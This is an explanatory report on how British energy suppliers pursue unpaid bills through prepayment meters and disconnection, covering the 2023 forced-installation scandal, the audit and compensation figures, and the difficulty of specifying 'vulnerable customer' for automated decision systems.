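# Specifying vulnerability as an objective for automated debt and disconnection decisions

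## How does an unpaid energy bill lead to disconnection, and what is automated?

In Great Britain, households buy gas and electricity from competing private suppliers licensed by the regulator, Ofgem. When a household stops paying, its supplier follows a series of steps called the debt path, which starts with reminders and can end with a prepayment meter or disconnection. The law and the licences require suppliers to take particular care over "vulnerable" customers, roughly those who are more likely than others to come to harm, would suffer worse harm, or are less able to protect their own interests.

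Suppliers run the debt process across millions of accounts, and computers do much of the work. Computers need exact instructions, but the word "vulnerable" is imprecise. Engineers call this a specification problem, meaning that the goal a system's builders manage to write down differs slightly from what they want.

### How much households owe

Ofgem's national total includes a bill once it is more than about 90 days late. Ofgem calls the sum "debt" if the customer has agreed a plan to repay it and "arrears" if not; "energy debt" below means both. StepChange's *New rise in energy debt highlights urgent need for social tariff* (2026), a debt charity's response to the official release, puts the total at £4.79 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 15% more than a year earlier. This is the latest official figure with a clear date. The total was £4.43 billion in June 2025, already 71% more than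 in 2023, according to Ofgem's *Debt strategy update*. It has probably passed the first-quarter figure by now. *End Energy Debt*, from the campaign group Debt Justice, cited a "record £5 billion" in late November 2026 without naming a quarter, and typical bills are due to rise by 26% in January 2027.

Energy UK, the suppliers' trade body, gives a larger figure because it counts bills from 30 days late. *Energy debt* (2026), published in February, put this figure at about £5.5 billion, and StepChange (2026) reported that it had reached £6 billion by August. Energy UK points out that the gap between the two counts has stayed near £1 billion for years, and takes this as a sign that bills a month late tend to remain unpaid. This inference is weak, because the gap would look the same if most people paid in their second or third month and new late payers took their place.

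The debt has grown mainly because customers in debt owe more. Between late 2021 and late 2025, on Energy UK's reading of Ofgem's data, the number of indebted electricity accounts rose only from about 1.7 million to about 2 million. Over the same period, the average sum owed without a repayment plan rose from around £1,500 to more than £3,200. Three quarters of the debt, £3.6 billion, has no repayment arrangement, according to BFY Group's *Domestic energy debt reaches £4.79bn as the intervention gap widens*, a consultancy's analysis of the first-quarter figures. Other customers pay part of the cost, which Ofgem put at about £52 a year on a typical bill in November 2025.

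### From a missed bill to a warrant

The path to disconnection usually begins with a failed direct debit or an unpaid bill. When a direct debit fails, the account moves to "standard credit", under which the customer pays each bill as it arrives. About 16% of customers pay this way, and Ofgem estimates that the costs of debt alone make it £135 more expensive. The first missed payment can therefore raise the price for a household that may be short of money.

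Some energy debts begin before the supplier knows whom to bill. In Britain, people can generally use energy from the day they move into a home, even if they haven't opened an account, and the supplier may not learn who lives there for weeks or months. Suppliers' evidence to Ofgem suggested that home moves may account for 20% to 40% of all energy debt. Energy UK reports that suppliers have no details about the occupants of more than a million households. Suppliers have only a meter reading and an address for these homes, so they send reminders to "the occupier".

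The supplier then sends reminders by letter, text, email and telephone. If the customer answers, the supplier should offer a repayment plan, which adds an instalment for the old debt to the cost of current use. The instalment is supposed to depend on what the household can afford, which somebody has to find out by asking about income and outgoings. Ofgem has made it a priority to standardise how suppliers do this. If the customer does not answer, or breaks an agreed plan, the supplier can move to enforcement.

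Under the Electricity Act 1989 and the Gas Act 1986, a supplier may fit a prepayment meter or cut off the supply once a written demand has gone unpaid for 28 days, provided it gives at least seven days' notice. If the supplier needs to enter a home and the occupier refuses or does not answer the door, it must ask a court for a warrant. Until early 2023, magistrates in England and Wales often approved these applications hundreds at a time, with little opportunity to consider each household.

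Suppliers now rarely cut a household off outright for non-payment, according to Ofgem, and have long preferred to install a prepayment meter. Prepayment meters have been harder to impose since 2023, when Ofgem tightened the rules after a scandal over forced installations. They made up 42% of repayment arrangements in mid-2025, the lowest share since 2022, according to BFY Group's *Energy debt hits record £4.43bn as doubts grow over interventions*. Disconnection remains a risk, though. Advisers class energy arrears as a "priority debt", meaning one with especially serious consequences if ignored, and Citizens Advice's *Getting support if you’re in energy debt* gives disconnection as the example.

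### How a prepayment meter collects a debt

A prepayment meter supplies energy only while it holds credit. Customers with older meters load a key or card at a shop, while those with smart meters can top up by phone or through an app. The supplier can also set the meter to recover an old debt, either as a fixed weekly sum or as a share of each top-up. The meter also deducts daily standing charges and repayments of any emergency credit, a small advance that keeps the supply on for a while after the money runs out.

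Suppose a household puts £20 on its meter. If it used £10 of emergency credit the week before and owes £5 a week towards its debt, it has £5 left for heat and light. The sums are invented, but the order of events is typical. If the household cannot top up for a fortnight, charges and debt instalments may continue to build up, so that its next payment buys even less.

When a customer's credit and emergency credit run out, the prepayment meter automatically opens a switch and cuts off the supply. This is usually called self-disconnection, though the customer may not have chosen it. No employee reviews the case that day, and no court is involved. Marathe and Roald (2023), in *Optimal Energy Rationing for Prepaid Electricity Customers*, describe the same difference in the United States. Utilities there must warn customers who pay by bill before disconnecting them, while prepaid customers can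 lose power automatically and immediately. They add that this is dangerous in extreme heat or cold and for people who are medically fragile, and that each disconnection and reconnection can cost the customer as much as $75.

Ofgem also reports the two kinds of disconnection separately in its *Debt and arrears indicators*, with one series for customers whom suppliers disconnected for non-payment and others for self-disconnection. The self-disconnection series begin in 2022 and cover only smart prepayment meters, because older meters send no signal when their credit runs out. The count of supplier disconnections can therefore be low even when a great many homes go without energy because they can't afford it.

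Smart meters change the enforcement step as well. A smart electricity meter contains a switch, a smart gas meter contains a valve, and both communicate with the supplier over a national data network. The supplier can send a command to change the meter between credit and prepayment or to cut off the supply. For safety, restoring gas normally requires someone at the property. The supplier must still give notice, but it needs no warrant because nobody enters the home. Remote control reduces the cost of enforcing a debt to almost nothing. It also removes the chance for a visiting engineer to notice a hospital bed or a baby.

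### Which steps run by themselves

Any large collections system relies mainly on triggers, flags, scores and batches. A trigger starts an action when a condition becomes true, such as a bill passing its thirtieth day. A flag marks an account to permit or block an action. A score is a number that estimates something about a customer, such as the chance that a reminder will lead to a payment. A batch is a group of accounts that meet some condition and that the system processes together.

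Suppliers can automate reminders with triggers, since these need only a date and a balance. The cut-off at zero credit is a trigger built into the meter. Suppliers' data also contains flags. Energy UK describes one, "do not install prepayment meter", for customers whose characteristics make such a meter unsuitable. It covers, among others, households made up only of elderly people, homes with a child under two, and people who need a continuous supply for medical reasons. Scores would be easy to build, and the age of a debt would be an obvious input. According to Energy UK, suppliers recovered 38% of debt less than a year old and 9% of older debt in 2024–25, which gives them a strong reason to act early.

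Other steps require judgement, or should. Somebody has to decide what a family can afford, whether a customer who hasn't responded is unwilling to pay or unwell, and whether a meter would be safe in a particular home. A court has to decide whether to grant a warrant. Even in these steps, a person may only approve what a program presents, and may formally decide a case that was selected automatically without anyone checking the selection.

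It is much harder to establish how suppliers divide the work between software and staff in practice. Ofgem's thirteen indicator charts cover balances, numbers of accounts, repayment rates and losses of supply. None shows the number of accounts that a rule picked out for enforcement, the share that an employee then reviewed, or the number of cases that a flag stopped. Energy UK's totals show that the prepayment marker exists and how much money it covers, but not how often it is wrong. An outsider cannot tell from these figures whether a given supplier ranks its debtors by a score, what goes into that score, or who may overrule it.

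In November 2025 Ofgem announced plans for trials in which suppliers would switch existing smart meters to prepayment when somebody moves home, so that new occupants have to make contact early. The trigger would be the move rather than a judgement about the person. Ofgem promised to design safeguards, but the switch would happen when the supplier knows least about who lives there.

### Objectives, proxies and errors

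An objective function is the quantity that a decision system is built to make as large or as small as possible. Marathe and Roald give a fully written-out example, designed to help a prepaid household ration its own electricity. Their program maximises

$$\sum_k \gamma_k \, SF_k$$

Here $SF_k$ is the time appliance $k$ was available when the household wanted it, divided by the total time the household wanted it, and $\gamma_k$ is a weight based on the household's own ranking of its appliances. With four appliances, the weights are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. In the case study, the refrigerator ranks first and the washing machine last.

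The program also has hard constraints, which a decision must meet even if breaking them would improve the total. One is that no appliance may run if doing so would take the prepaid balance to zero or below by the next time step.

The two researchers care about the value that people get from a limited amount of electricity. Value is hard to measure, so they use availability as a proxy. The proxy is reasonable but imperfect. For example, a refrigerator that had power for half the time it needed scores 0.5, though the food inside may be worth nothing.

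The number of disconnections is also a proxy in the debt process. If a regulator judged suppliers by it, a supplier could improve its record by moving customers it would otherwise disconnect to prepayment, where the same loss of supply would not count as a disconnection.

Suppose a program's objective is to reduce arrears. Two households each owe £1,200, are 120 days late and have answered none of four letters. The program estimates that imposing a prepayment meter would recover £500 from each over a year and cost £150, a net gain of £350. One household is a healthy couple who throw the letters away. The other is a woman of 82 who uses an electric oxygen machine and can no longer read her post. The program has the same numbers for both, so it ranks them equally. A program trained on past repayments might even put her first in the queue, because she cannot go without electricity and would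 top up before buying food, so it might predict recovering £700 from her.

The supplier can change the instructions in two ways. It can include harm in the objective, for example by subtracting £300 whenever a customer is vulnerable. Her case then still yields a gain of £50, so the supplier installs the meter. Or it can add a hard constraint that forbids this step for vulnerable customers, however much they owe.

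Both repairs assume that the program can identify who is vulnerable, but it has only a flag to go on. If nobody has recorded the oxygen machine, the woman is a false negative, a vulnerable household that the system treats as not vulnerable, and the hard constraint does not protect her. A false positive is a household that the system treats as vulnerable although it is not, for example because its record still shows a child under two when the child is now at school. The two errors affect different people. A false negative may leave a sick person without heat or power. A false positive leaves a debt uncollected, so the household owes more and more, and if it never pays, part of the debt is added to everyone else's bills. Widening the flag to cover more households reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

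According to the trade body Energy UK, about a quarter of the value of arrears is owed by customers with the prepayment marker, and about a tenth by people who received the Warm Home Discount, a bill rebate for poorer households, under its rules before a recent expansion. Some customers are in both groups, so around 70% of the money is owed by customers with neither flag, whose circumstances suppliers have no clear sign of. Energy UK wants wider use of smart prepayment and has an interest in stressing that some of these customers could pay, as some surely could. But it also cites an estimate by the consultancy Baringa that about three quarters of households in debt are financially vulnerable, a quarter of them extremely so. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give an error rate, because one counts pounds and the other households, and financial vulnerability is only one kind of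 vulnerability, but together they make it unsafe to treat a missing flag as evidence that a household is not vulnerable.

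## What went wrong in the British prepayment meter scandal?

In the early 2000s, the British energy regulator Ofgem mainly wanted suppliers to stop disconnecting customers who had not paid. The guidelines it issued in 2003 with energywatch, then the official consumer body, counted a rise in prepayment meters as a positive sign if disconnections fell. This history comes from Centrica's *Installation of prepayment meters under warrant* (2023), an inquiry by the parent company of British Gas into its own conduct, so the company had an interest in telling it. But it helps to explain how suppliers came to fit meters routinely without customers' consent.

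### From rising numbers to a ban

Energy prices more than doubled after October 2021, and more households fell behind on their bills. Citizens Advice's *Millions left in the cold and dark*, a press release of January 2023, estimated that suppliers forced 380,000 people onto prepayment meters in 2021 and 600,000 in 2022. The charity multiplied Ofgem's count of electricity meters changed to prepayment because of debt by the average household size. Ofgem had not yet published data for the last quarter of 2022, so the charity assumed it would match the third. At 2.4 people per household, 600,000 people is about 250,000 homes. Some of them may not have been forced, since a customer in debt can agree to a prepayment meter. The increase of more than half between the two years is more reliable than either total, because the charity used much the same method for both.

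Suppliers that applied for a warrant nearly always got one. Magistrates granted 367,084 energy warrants in 2022 and refused 56, according to a Ministry of Justice parliamentary answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. In 2019 they granted 277,142 and refused 1,824. These totals include warrants for other purposes, such as investigating suspected theft, because the ministry could not separate the ones for prepayment meters. The law gave magistrates little reason to refuse, since suppliers did not have to show that a warrant was a last resort. A motion in the UK Parliament drew attention to newspaper reports that magistrates were approving warrants in batches.

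In October 2022, Citizens Advice sent Ofgem evidence that suppliers were breaking the rules by moving disabled and ill customers to prepayment. Ofgem wrote to suppliers in November to remind them of their duties. Citizens Advice's *Kept in the dark* (2023) reported that calls to its helpline in December suggested the practice was continuing.

On 1 February 2023, The Times published an undercover investigation. Its reporter, named by Press Gazette as Paul Morgan-Bentley, had taken a job with Arvato Financial Solutions, the contractor that obtained and carried out warrants for British Gas. He accompanied agents who used locksmiths to enter homes and fit meters. According to The Independent's *British Gas debt collectors broke into vulnerable customers’ homes*, the agents did this even when they knew that customers had "extreme vulnerabilities".

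Six weeks later, MPs put some of the cases to Centrica's chief executive, Chris O'Shea, at a hearing recorded in the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Prepayment meters* (2023). One concerned a mother of four whose youngest child was four weeks old. O'Shea replied that British Gas had tried to contact her about 50 times, that she owed more than £3,000, and that the agents left without fitting a meter as soon as they saw the baby. The safeguard therefore protected her only after British Gas had obtained a warrant and sent agents to her home. O'Shea did not have details of two other cases, which involved a woman with bipolar disorder and a partially sighted woman with mobility problems.

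Within days, suppliers stopped installing prepayment meters under warrant. On 2 February Ofgem (2023) asked every supplier to pause these installations and to review its contracts with agents, "including any relevant incentive structures". It also opened an investigation into British Gas. The courts stopped hearing warrant applications on 6 February.

To resume installations under warrant, suppliers had to commission independent audits, identify wrongly fitted meters, and offer those customers compensation and a return to their previous payment method. A second audit then had to confirm that they were ready to follow new rules. These require at least ten attempts to contact the customer and a welfare visit, and forbid installation in some households. Ofgem cleared the first three suppliers, ScottishPower, EDF and Octopus, in January 2024. British Gas has still not resumed installations under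 warrant.

The courts also resumed handling applications in batches. *Directions from the Senior Presiding Judge and Chief Magistrate* (Edis, 2024) required suppliers to submit their applications as a data file and confirm on oath the facts common to all of them. It recommends that magistrates then question the supplier on five cases from a list of under 100, or ten from a longer one, and grant the rest together if satisfied. This is a weak test for individual errors. If a tenth of the households on a long list were unsuitable for a meter, ten cases picked at random would include none of them about a third of the time. Even when such a case comes up, the magistrate usually hears only what the supplier knows. The Lady Chief Justice has nevertheless backed the system, according to Nation.Cymru, a Welsh news site.

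### What contractors' agents were paid for

City A.M.'s *British Gas and other energy firms under the spotlight for prepayment meters* reported that Arvato used bonuses to encourage its debt collectors to force-fit meters. Ofgem asked for details of the bonus system at once, according to Law Society Gazette Ireland's *British Gas to cease using warrants to enter homes*.

Centrica's inquiry gave a different account. It confirmed that part of the agents' pay was variable, but found that the scheme did not pay more for any particular outcome. The variable part depended largely on how long an agent spent in the home reaching a suitable solution, so a repayment plan earned the agent as much as a meter.

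Both accounts could be true, because agents who earned the same bonus for a plan or a meter were still paid for fitting meters. It matters more whether they earned as much when they found a sick customer and left without arranging either, which is unclear from Centrica's description. The inquiry found that the scheme took too little account of meters fitted against policy, and that bonuses could not be reclaimed from agents who persistently fell short. When Ofgem closed its British Gas case in 2026, its summary of the most serious breaches did not mention agents' pay. The claim that agents earned bonuses specifically for fitting meters therefore rests on press reports. Applicants for warrants must now confirm to the court that no staff are "incentivised by the number of pre-payment meters they install".

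### The British Gas audit

The best evidence on how often things went wrong comes from an audit that Ofgem commissioned from the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) and reported in its *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026). The auditors randomly sampled 383 of the 202,617 "customer journeys" over the five years to February 2023. A journey was the history of a customer whose smart meter British Gas had remotely switched to prepayment, or against whom it had pursued a warrant, whether or not it used the warrant.

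In 32 journeys, British Gas could not show that it had adequately tried to find out whether the customer was vulnerable. In 40, or 10.4%, it installed a prepayment meter, or left the customer on one, when this was not "safe and reasonably practicable". That legal test depends on whether the customer can operate and top up the meter and whether losing supply would endanger someone's health. In 23 journeys, a warrant went ahead without an adequate risk assessment even though the account had risk markers.

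A sample of 383 leaves some room for chance. The usual 95% range for the unsafe share is

$$0.104 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.104 \times 0.896}{383}} \approx 0.104 \pm 0.031$$

or about 7% to 14%. Ofgem considered it reasonable to extend the results to all 202,617 journeys. The table does this with the same formula.

| Finding | Journeys in sample | Share | 95% range | Implied total (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
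| No evidence of an adequate attempt to identify vulnerability | 32 | 8.4% | 6–11% | 17,000 (11,000–23,000) |
| On prepayment when not safe and practicable | 40 | 10.4% | 7–14% | 21,000 (15,000–27,000) |
| Warrant pursued despite risk markers, without adequate assessment | 23 | 6.0% | 4–8% | 12,000 (7,000–17,000) |

Adding the totals may count some customers more than once, because one customer can suffer all three failures. The 10.4% probably understates the risk to people who got a meter, because the 202,617 journeys include warrants that British Gas never carried out and that therefore led to no forced installation.

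PwC found unfair treatment in almost 20% of the accounts. In some cases, British Gas pursued a warrant when the customer had asked for a repayment plan or had offered to take a prepayment meter voluntarily. In what Ofgem calls a "substantial proportion" of cases, the files were too poor for the auditors to properly assess whether British Gas had paid enough attention to safety.

### Why eight other suppliers appeared to do better

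Ofgem's review of eight other suppliers found a far lower rate. *Suppliers commit to a further £18.6million customer compensation and debt write off*, a press release of May 2025, estimated that fewer than 1% of installations under warrant were unsafe. The final report, *Market compliance review* (2026), counts warrants and remote switches together and reports 1,925 meters that suppliers should not have installed, out of more than 150,000 accounts. That is about 1.3%, an eighth of the British Gas rate.

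Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since even the bottom of the British Gas range is more than five times 1.3%. The review covered January 2022 to January 2023, while the audit covered five years, which would raise British Gas's average if the company had been much worse in 2018 and then improved. Ofgem gives no figures by year, but it found that British Gas did not sustain the improvements it made after earlier warnings, so the difference in periods probably explains little. The difference in populations makes the gap harder to explain, because the British Gas total includes warrants that never led to a meter.

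The difference in tests probably matters most. At British Gas, outside auditors examined files chosen at random. The figure for the other eight suppliers comes from their own reassessment of customers' accounts, which they had to carry out after independent audits. Their records were often poor, and nearly 31,000 of their customers qualified for payments in a category that covers procedural slips, bad data and bad record-keeping. If nobody wrote down that a customer used a ventilator, someone who reads the file two years later will probably conclude that the meter was safe.

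Centrica's inquiry suggests that much can depend on the test. Its reviewers examined 321 installations under warrant, 272 chosen at random from 2022 and 49 connected with The Times' reporter. They judged 293 compliant and only 2, or 0.6%, unsuitable. They could not settle the other 26. In half of these, the agent had not properly explained why the installation went ahead despite a recorded vulnerability, and in the other half the records were insufficient.

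Counting the 26 as failures raises the rate to 8.7%. The inquiry also accepted 14 installations where the customer was out and the file mentioned a vulnerability, because British Gas had tried repeatedly to make contact. Counting these as failures too raises the rate to 13%. The same files can therefore give a rate anywhere from 0.6% to 13%, depending on whether the supplier has to prove that a meter was safe or a critic has to prove that it wasn't. PwC's 10.4% is within that range.

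Differences in method could therefore explain most of the gap between British Gas and the rest, though British Gas may also have been worse. Ofgem has published no audit like PwC's for the other eight suppliers. Without one, both 1.3% and 10.4% are poor estimates of the industry's error rate.

### What the suppliers paid

In May 2025 the eight suppliers agreed to pay £5.6 million in compensation and write off £13 million of debt, which Ofgem reported as a total of £18.6 million. Ofgem's larger total of £73.6 million adds the £55 million in hardship payments and debt relief that suppliers had already given affected customers. Suppliers later found more customers who were due money, and compensation rose to just over £7 million. The full sum is now about £75 million, of which only the £7 million is compensation, though Ofgem's 2026 press releases still use the older total. Ofgem set the standard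 payment at £1,000 for an unsafe installation and £500 where a supplier had failed to consider a vulnerability.

Ofgem announced the British Gas settlement on 15 May 2026. The company accepted that it had fallen short and agreed to pay £20 million into a redress fund, compensate customers affected from 2018 to 2021 (it had already paid some from 2022 and 2023), and write off up to £70 million of vulnerable customers' energy debt. It will also set up an advisory panel on vulnerable customers in debt and finish a £22.4 million support package that it began in 2023. Adding these sums together would overstate the cost to British Gas, because the £70 million is a maximum, part of it may count as compensation, and the company might never have collected much of that debt.

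A second case closed on 3 June. Ofgem's *Decision to close investigation into OVO Energy Limited prepayment meter practices* (2026) records a payment of £7 million to the redress fund and £3.4 million in credit and debt relief. The case mainly concerned OVO's failure to monitor vulnerable customers who already had prepayment meters, including those who lost supply. Ofgem has separately been investigating Utilita, a prepayment specialist, since November 2024.

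### Where the protections failed

Some households had no vulnerability marker on their account. They include those in the 32 journeys without an adequate attempt to identify vulnerability. Ofgem found that some of the other suppliers did not record vulnerabilities that customers had told them about. Information was also lost when customers moved between suppliers. Centrica describes a household that British Gas took over from a failed supplier in 2021 without any vulnerability data. After the debt passed £650, British Gas obtained a warrant. The agent who visited found a three-week-old baby and called the company's specialist debt team, and the installation did not go ahead.

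Customers could find it hard to report a problem themselves. Ofgem's then chief executive, Jonathan Brearley, told the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee that half the calls to E.ON, a large supplier, ended before anyone answered.

In other cases, including the 23 British Gas journeys, the marker existed but the process continued anyway. Ofgem also found that some suppliers did not automatically exclude customers registered on the Priority Services Register as medically dependent on their supply, although other checks usually stopped those installations.

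Arvato's agents learned of British Gas customers' vulnerabilities from weekly spreadsheets, according to the committee's chair. O'Shea said that British Gas sometimes sent a "proceed with caution" notice when it suspected a vulnerability but could not confirm it. Such a notice leaves the decision to an agent who has a warrant and, often, a locksmith waiting. City A.M.'s *Meter scandal* reported that Arvato's managing director insisted British Gas approved every visit. O'Shea said that the approval came from British Gas's head of customer debt collection. There were about 58,000 visits in 2022, or more than 200 each working day, which is far too many for one person to consider individually.

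Installing a prepayment meter was not always wrong when the account had a vulnerability marker. In one of Centrica's cases, the account recorded mental health problems, and the agent learned at the visit that the customer was pregnant, had a disabled son and lived in a domestic violence refuge. But she had repeatedly asked for a prepayment meter through the council, and said she had let the debt build up so that British Gas would install one. The agent went ahead with the installation without the usual call to the specialist team. Centrica defended the result, which may have been right, but a simple count of ignored markers would include it as a failure.

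British Gas's managers had known about some of these problems for years. An external review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021 both reported performance failings, some involving an offshore contractor. Ofgem concluded that the company did too little until the regulator began investigating. Quality checks were weak but had still shown poor performance. In 2023, Centrica's inquiry had praised Arvato's quality checks as "frequent, extensive". O'Shea told MPs that, to the best of his knowledge, the board's audit and risk committee had never received a report on the issue, because nobody had established a breach. He also said that internal auditors had accompanied Arvato's agents weeks before The Times' report and found nothing wrong.

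Ofgem missed it as well. In September 2022 it reviewed how suppliers treated vulnerable customers and placed only British Gas in its best category, "no material weaknesses". Brearley told MPs that the review had noted problems with the company's contractors, but he conceded that Arvato's behaviour and the review's picture of British Gas "simply do not match". The committee's chair suggested that the regulator had looked too much at policy documents and too little at what happened to customers. Ofgem's retail director answered that some reviews had examined outcomes and that the new one would do more of this. Ofgem later described the same weakness at OVO, where staff did not reliably follow policies that were appropriate on paper.

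Suppliers did all this under pressure to recover debt. Centrica points out that Ofgem's cap on energy prices allows for bad debt at the level of a relatively low-cost supplier, so a company that collects less than its rivals bears the difference. Exempting customers is expensive. The 75,000 whom British Gas had permanently excluded from forced installation by 2023 owed £90 million, an average of £1,200 each. Some of the eight suppliers accepted only full payment or a meter on the day of a warrant. It is hard to tell how much harm this pressure caused, because neither the audit nor the review measured it. Ofgem attributes most of the unsafe installations at the eight suppliers to human error and poor quality checks, but a company under less pressure to collect might have paid for better checks.

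### What the case can show about automation

These findings concern staff, contractors and procedures, not AI systems. Ofgem's decisions do not describe any model used to score customers or decide whom to pursue. The scandal is therefore not evidence that an algorithm treated vulnerable people unfairly. It also does not show that an algorithm would have protected them better, because nobody tested one on these accounts.

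Some of the failures came from too little automation. A hard constraint on accounts with a medical marker would have stopped a supplier from pursuing those customers by mistake, without relying on an agent to remember the procedure.

Simple rules also did harm without any AI. When some suppliers could not reach a customer, they set the new meter to collect the debt at a high default rate and lowered the rate only if the customer got in touch. People too ill or confused to call stayed on the high rate, even if they could not afford it.

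The case also suggests that adding human approvals may not make such a process safe. According to Centrica, British Gas checked the customer's record before applying for a warrant, a magistrate considered the application, and British Gas checked the record again within 24 hours of the visit. These checks relied largely on the same record, so a gap in it could make all three fail.

Home visits could reveal vulnerabilities that the records had missed. In 2022, after obtaining warrants, British Gas abandoned installations in about 4,000 cases because it found a vulnerability, equal to roughly 7% of the homes its agents visited. Some of these customers may already have had a "proceed with caution" notice, so the figure is not an exact count of the vulnerabilities missing from the records.

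Suppliers can switch smart meters to prepayment remotely, without visiting the home, and British Gas's figures imply that it did this about 6,300 times in 2022. Citizens Advice describes the case of Rona, a disabled woman whose supplier switched her smart meter to prepayment just before Christmas that year. She thought it was a power cut and spent the night in the dark with her daughter. The next day she told the supplier that she was on the Priority Services Register and could not reach the meter from her wheelchair, but it left her on prepayment.

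## What does it mean to call a customer vulnerable?

Rona was vulnerable on any reasonable definition, and her supplier only had to listen to her to find that out. Many households on the debt path are harder to classify. Dawn, an invented customer, is 44, works as a cleaner and rents a damp flat with her son Kai, who is nine and has asthma. Her husband looked after the bills until he died in March. By September she owes £900 and has stopped opening her supplier's letters. In October the supplier switches her smart meter to prepayment. The following spring she finds a better-paid job, but she still owes most of the money.

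Regulators and philosophers would disagree about whether Dawn is vulnerable, when her vulnerability began and when it ends. Anyone building a debt system has to choose between their answers, because each requires different data.

### Ofgem's definition

Ofgem put a definition into suppliers' licences in 2017 and repeated it in its *Consumer Vulnerability Strategy* (2025). A customer is in a vulnerable situation if "personal circumstances and characteristics" lead to at least one of the following:

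- being "significantly less able" than other customers to "protect or represent his or her interests";
- being "significantly more likely than a typical Domestic Customer to suffer detriment";
- facing detriment that "is likely to be more substantial".

The comparison throughout is with a "typical" customer. "Detriment" is the regulators' word for harm of any kind, including money lost, a cold home or a complaint that the customer gives up on. The licence joins the conditions with "and/or", so one is enough. In symbols, a customer is vulnerable if

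$$a \ll a_{\text{typ}} \quad \text{or} \quad p \gg p_{\text{typ}} \quad \text{or} \quad s > s_{\text{typ}}$$

where $a$ is the customer's ability to protect his or her interests, $p$ is the chance of detriment, $s$ is its severity, and the subscript marks the typical customer. On a literal reading, "significantly" applies to ability and likelihood but not to severity, so harm only slightly worse than usual would qualify. Ofgem probably doesn't intend this, but a programmer who copied the licence word for word would build it.

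A customer can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A wealthy man with dementia who pays by direct debit has little ability to challenge a wrong bill, but is unlikely to lose his supply. Someone who relies on a ventilator may be well organised and top up her prepayment meter early. Suppose she has a 0.5% chance of running out of credit in a given month, the typical prepayment customer has a 10% chance, and losing power would harm her ten times as much. Her expected harm is then 0.005 × 10 = 0.05, compared with 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 for the typical customer. A program that ranked customers by expected harm would put her below the typical customer, although she is plainly vulnerable because losing power would harm her so severely.

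The definition also doesn't set a threshold. Suppose a typical household has a 2% chance of going without heating for a day this winter, and Dawn has an 8% chance. If one supplier counts three times the typical risk as significant and another counts five times, only the first would classify Dawn as vulnerable. Now suppose energy prices jump, raising the typical risk to 5% and Dawn's to 10%. Dawn is in more danger than before, but her risk is now only twice the typical one, so neither supplier would classify her as vulnerable. Any purely relative definition has this flaw, which matters most in a crisis that hurts nearly everyone.

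Whether a customer counts as vulnerable also depends on whom the supplier compares them with. StepChange (2024) found that 74% of its clients with energy arrears had a vulnerability beyond their finances, most often a mental health problem, compared with 51% of all its clients. People who seek debt advice may differ from other debtors, but the figure suggests that vulnerability is common among customers in arrears. The licence requires a supplier to compare Dawn with all its customers, and by that standard she and most of the people it is pursuing for debt may qualify. If its analysts build a score using only accounts in arrears, she may not stand out, because they will be comparing her with other people in difficulty.

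Suppliers noticed some of these gaps when Ofgem consulted on the 2017 rules. One large company asked what level of detriment would count as unreasonable, and others wanted guidance on the new terms. Ofgem declined in its *Decision to modify the domestic and non-domestic Standards of Conduct* (2017). It wanted suppliers to think about the effect of their actions on each customer, and feared that stating a level would encourage them to work out how much harm they could get away with. This is a good reason to leave a trained adviser some discretion, but a program can't use discretion in this way and needs a number. If the regulator doesn't set one, the supplier's own staff will, usually without publishing it.

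Another difficulty is that the licence defines the vulnerability of a customer, but a power cut affects everyone in the home, including Kai, who has no account with the supplier. Ofgem's *Consumer Vulnerability Strategy* (2013), where the definition first appeared, asks companies to consider the whole household as well as the person named on the bill. A database with one row for each account holder has no obvious place to record Kai's asthma.

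### Whether the market is part of the definition

The 2013 version described personal circumstances that "combine with aspects of the market" to put a customer at risk, but the licence leaves out the reference to the market. *Standards of Conduct for suppliers in the retail energy market* (2017), Ofgem's consultation before the licence change, explains the omission. The rules apply to suppliers' dealings with "Domestic Customers", who are by definition in the energy market, so Ofgem considered a second reference to the market unnecessary.

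Most consumer groups objected strongly because they thought the change would obscure the idea that suppliers can make people vulnerable. Two suppliers also worried that it would blur the limits of their responsibility. Ofgem replied that a supplier must take a customer's vulnerability into account whether or not the supplier caused it.

That reply covers what a supplier must do once it finds a vulnerable person, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Calling Dawn a customer means she is in the market, but not that anything in the market put her at risk. An engineer who reads only the licence would look for facts about Dawn, such as her income, her bereavement and her son's health. One who reads the 2013 version would also look at the company's conduct, including the letters it sends, how long it takes to answer the telephone and the meter it plans to impose.

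Ofgem has kept the broader idea. It used the 2013 wording again in its 2024 consultation, *Consumer Vulnerability Strategy Refresh*, but returned to the licence wording in 2025. In the guidance in its 2025 strategy, Ofgem still warns that markets can cause or worsen vulnerability. It also lists having a prepayment meter among the circumstances that raise a customer's risk, so a supplier that imposes one adds a risk factor that Ofgem recognises.

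Some companies prefer the older version. *Vulnerability Strategy 2025* (2025), from the local electricity network operator UK Power Networks, gives the example of a blind customer. It argues that the customer can become vulnerable when a utility company fails to notice that they need letters in braille and an accessible smart meter display, not because of blindness itself. This usefully places responsibility on the company, but it fits some conditions better than others, since a power cut would be dangerous to a person on a ventilator however good the company's service was.

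### The Financial Conduct Authority and the European Union

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, lenders and insurers, keeps the company's behaviour in its definition. According to the FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), a vulnerable customer is "especially susceptible to harm" because of personal circumstances, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk on which everyone has a place, and names four "drivers" that move people along it:

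- health, which includes physical and mental illness and cognitive impairment;
- life events, such as bereavement, losing a job or taking on the care of a relative;
- resilience, meaning the ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock;
- capability, which includes literacy, numeracy and confidence with money.

Dawn has at least two of these. Her husband's death is a life event, and she has no savings to absorb the loss of his income. She may have a third, since she had never managed the bills. Kai's asthma would count under health if he were the customer.

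The drivers are easier to turn into data than Ofgem's conditions, and the FCA has done so in a large survey. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), a legal news site's summary of the results, reports that 26.4 million UK adults, or 49%, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in May 2024, down from 52% two years earlier. A system that protected everyone with a driver would therefore protect about half of all adults before considering their energy debts. The FCA stresses that many people with these drivers will come to no harm. A bank can use the drivers to decide where to look more closely, but the FCA did not design them as a test for when a supplier should stop enforcement.

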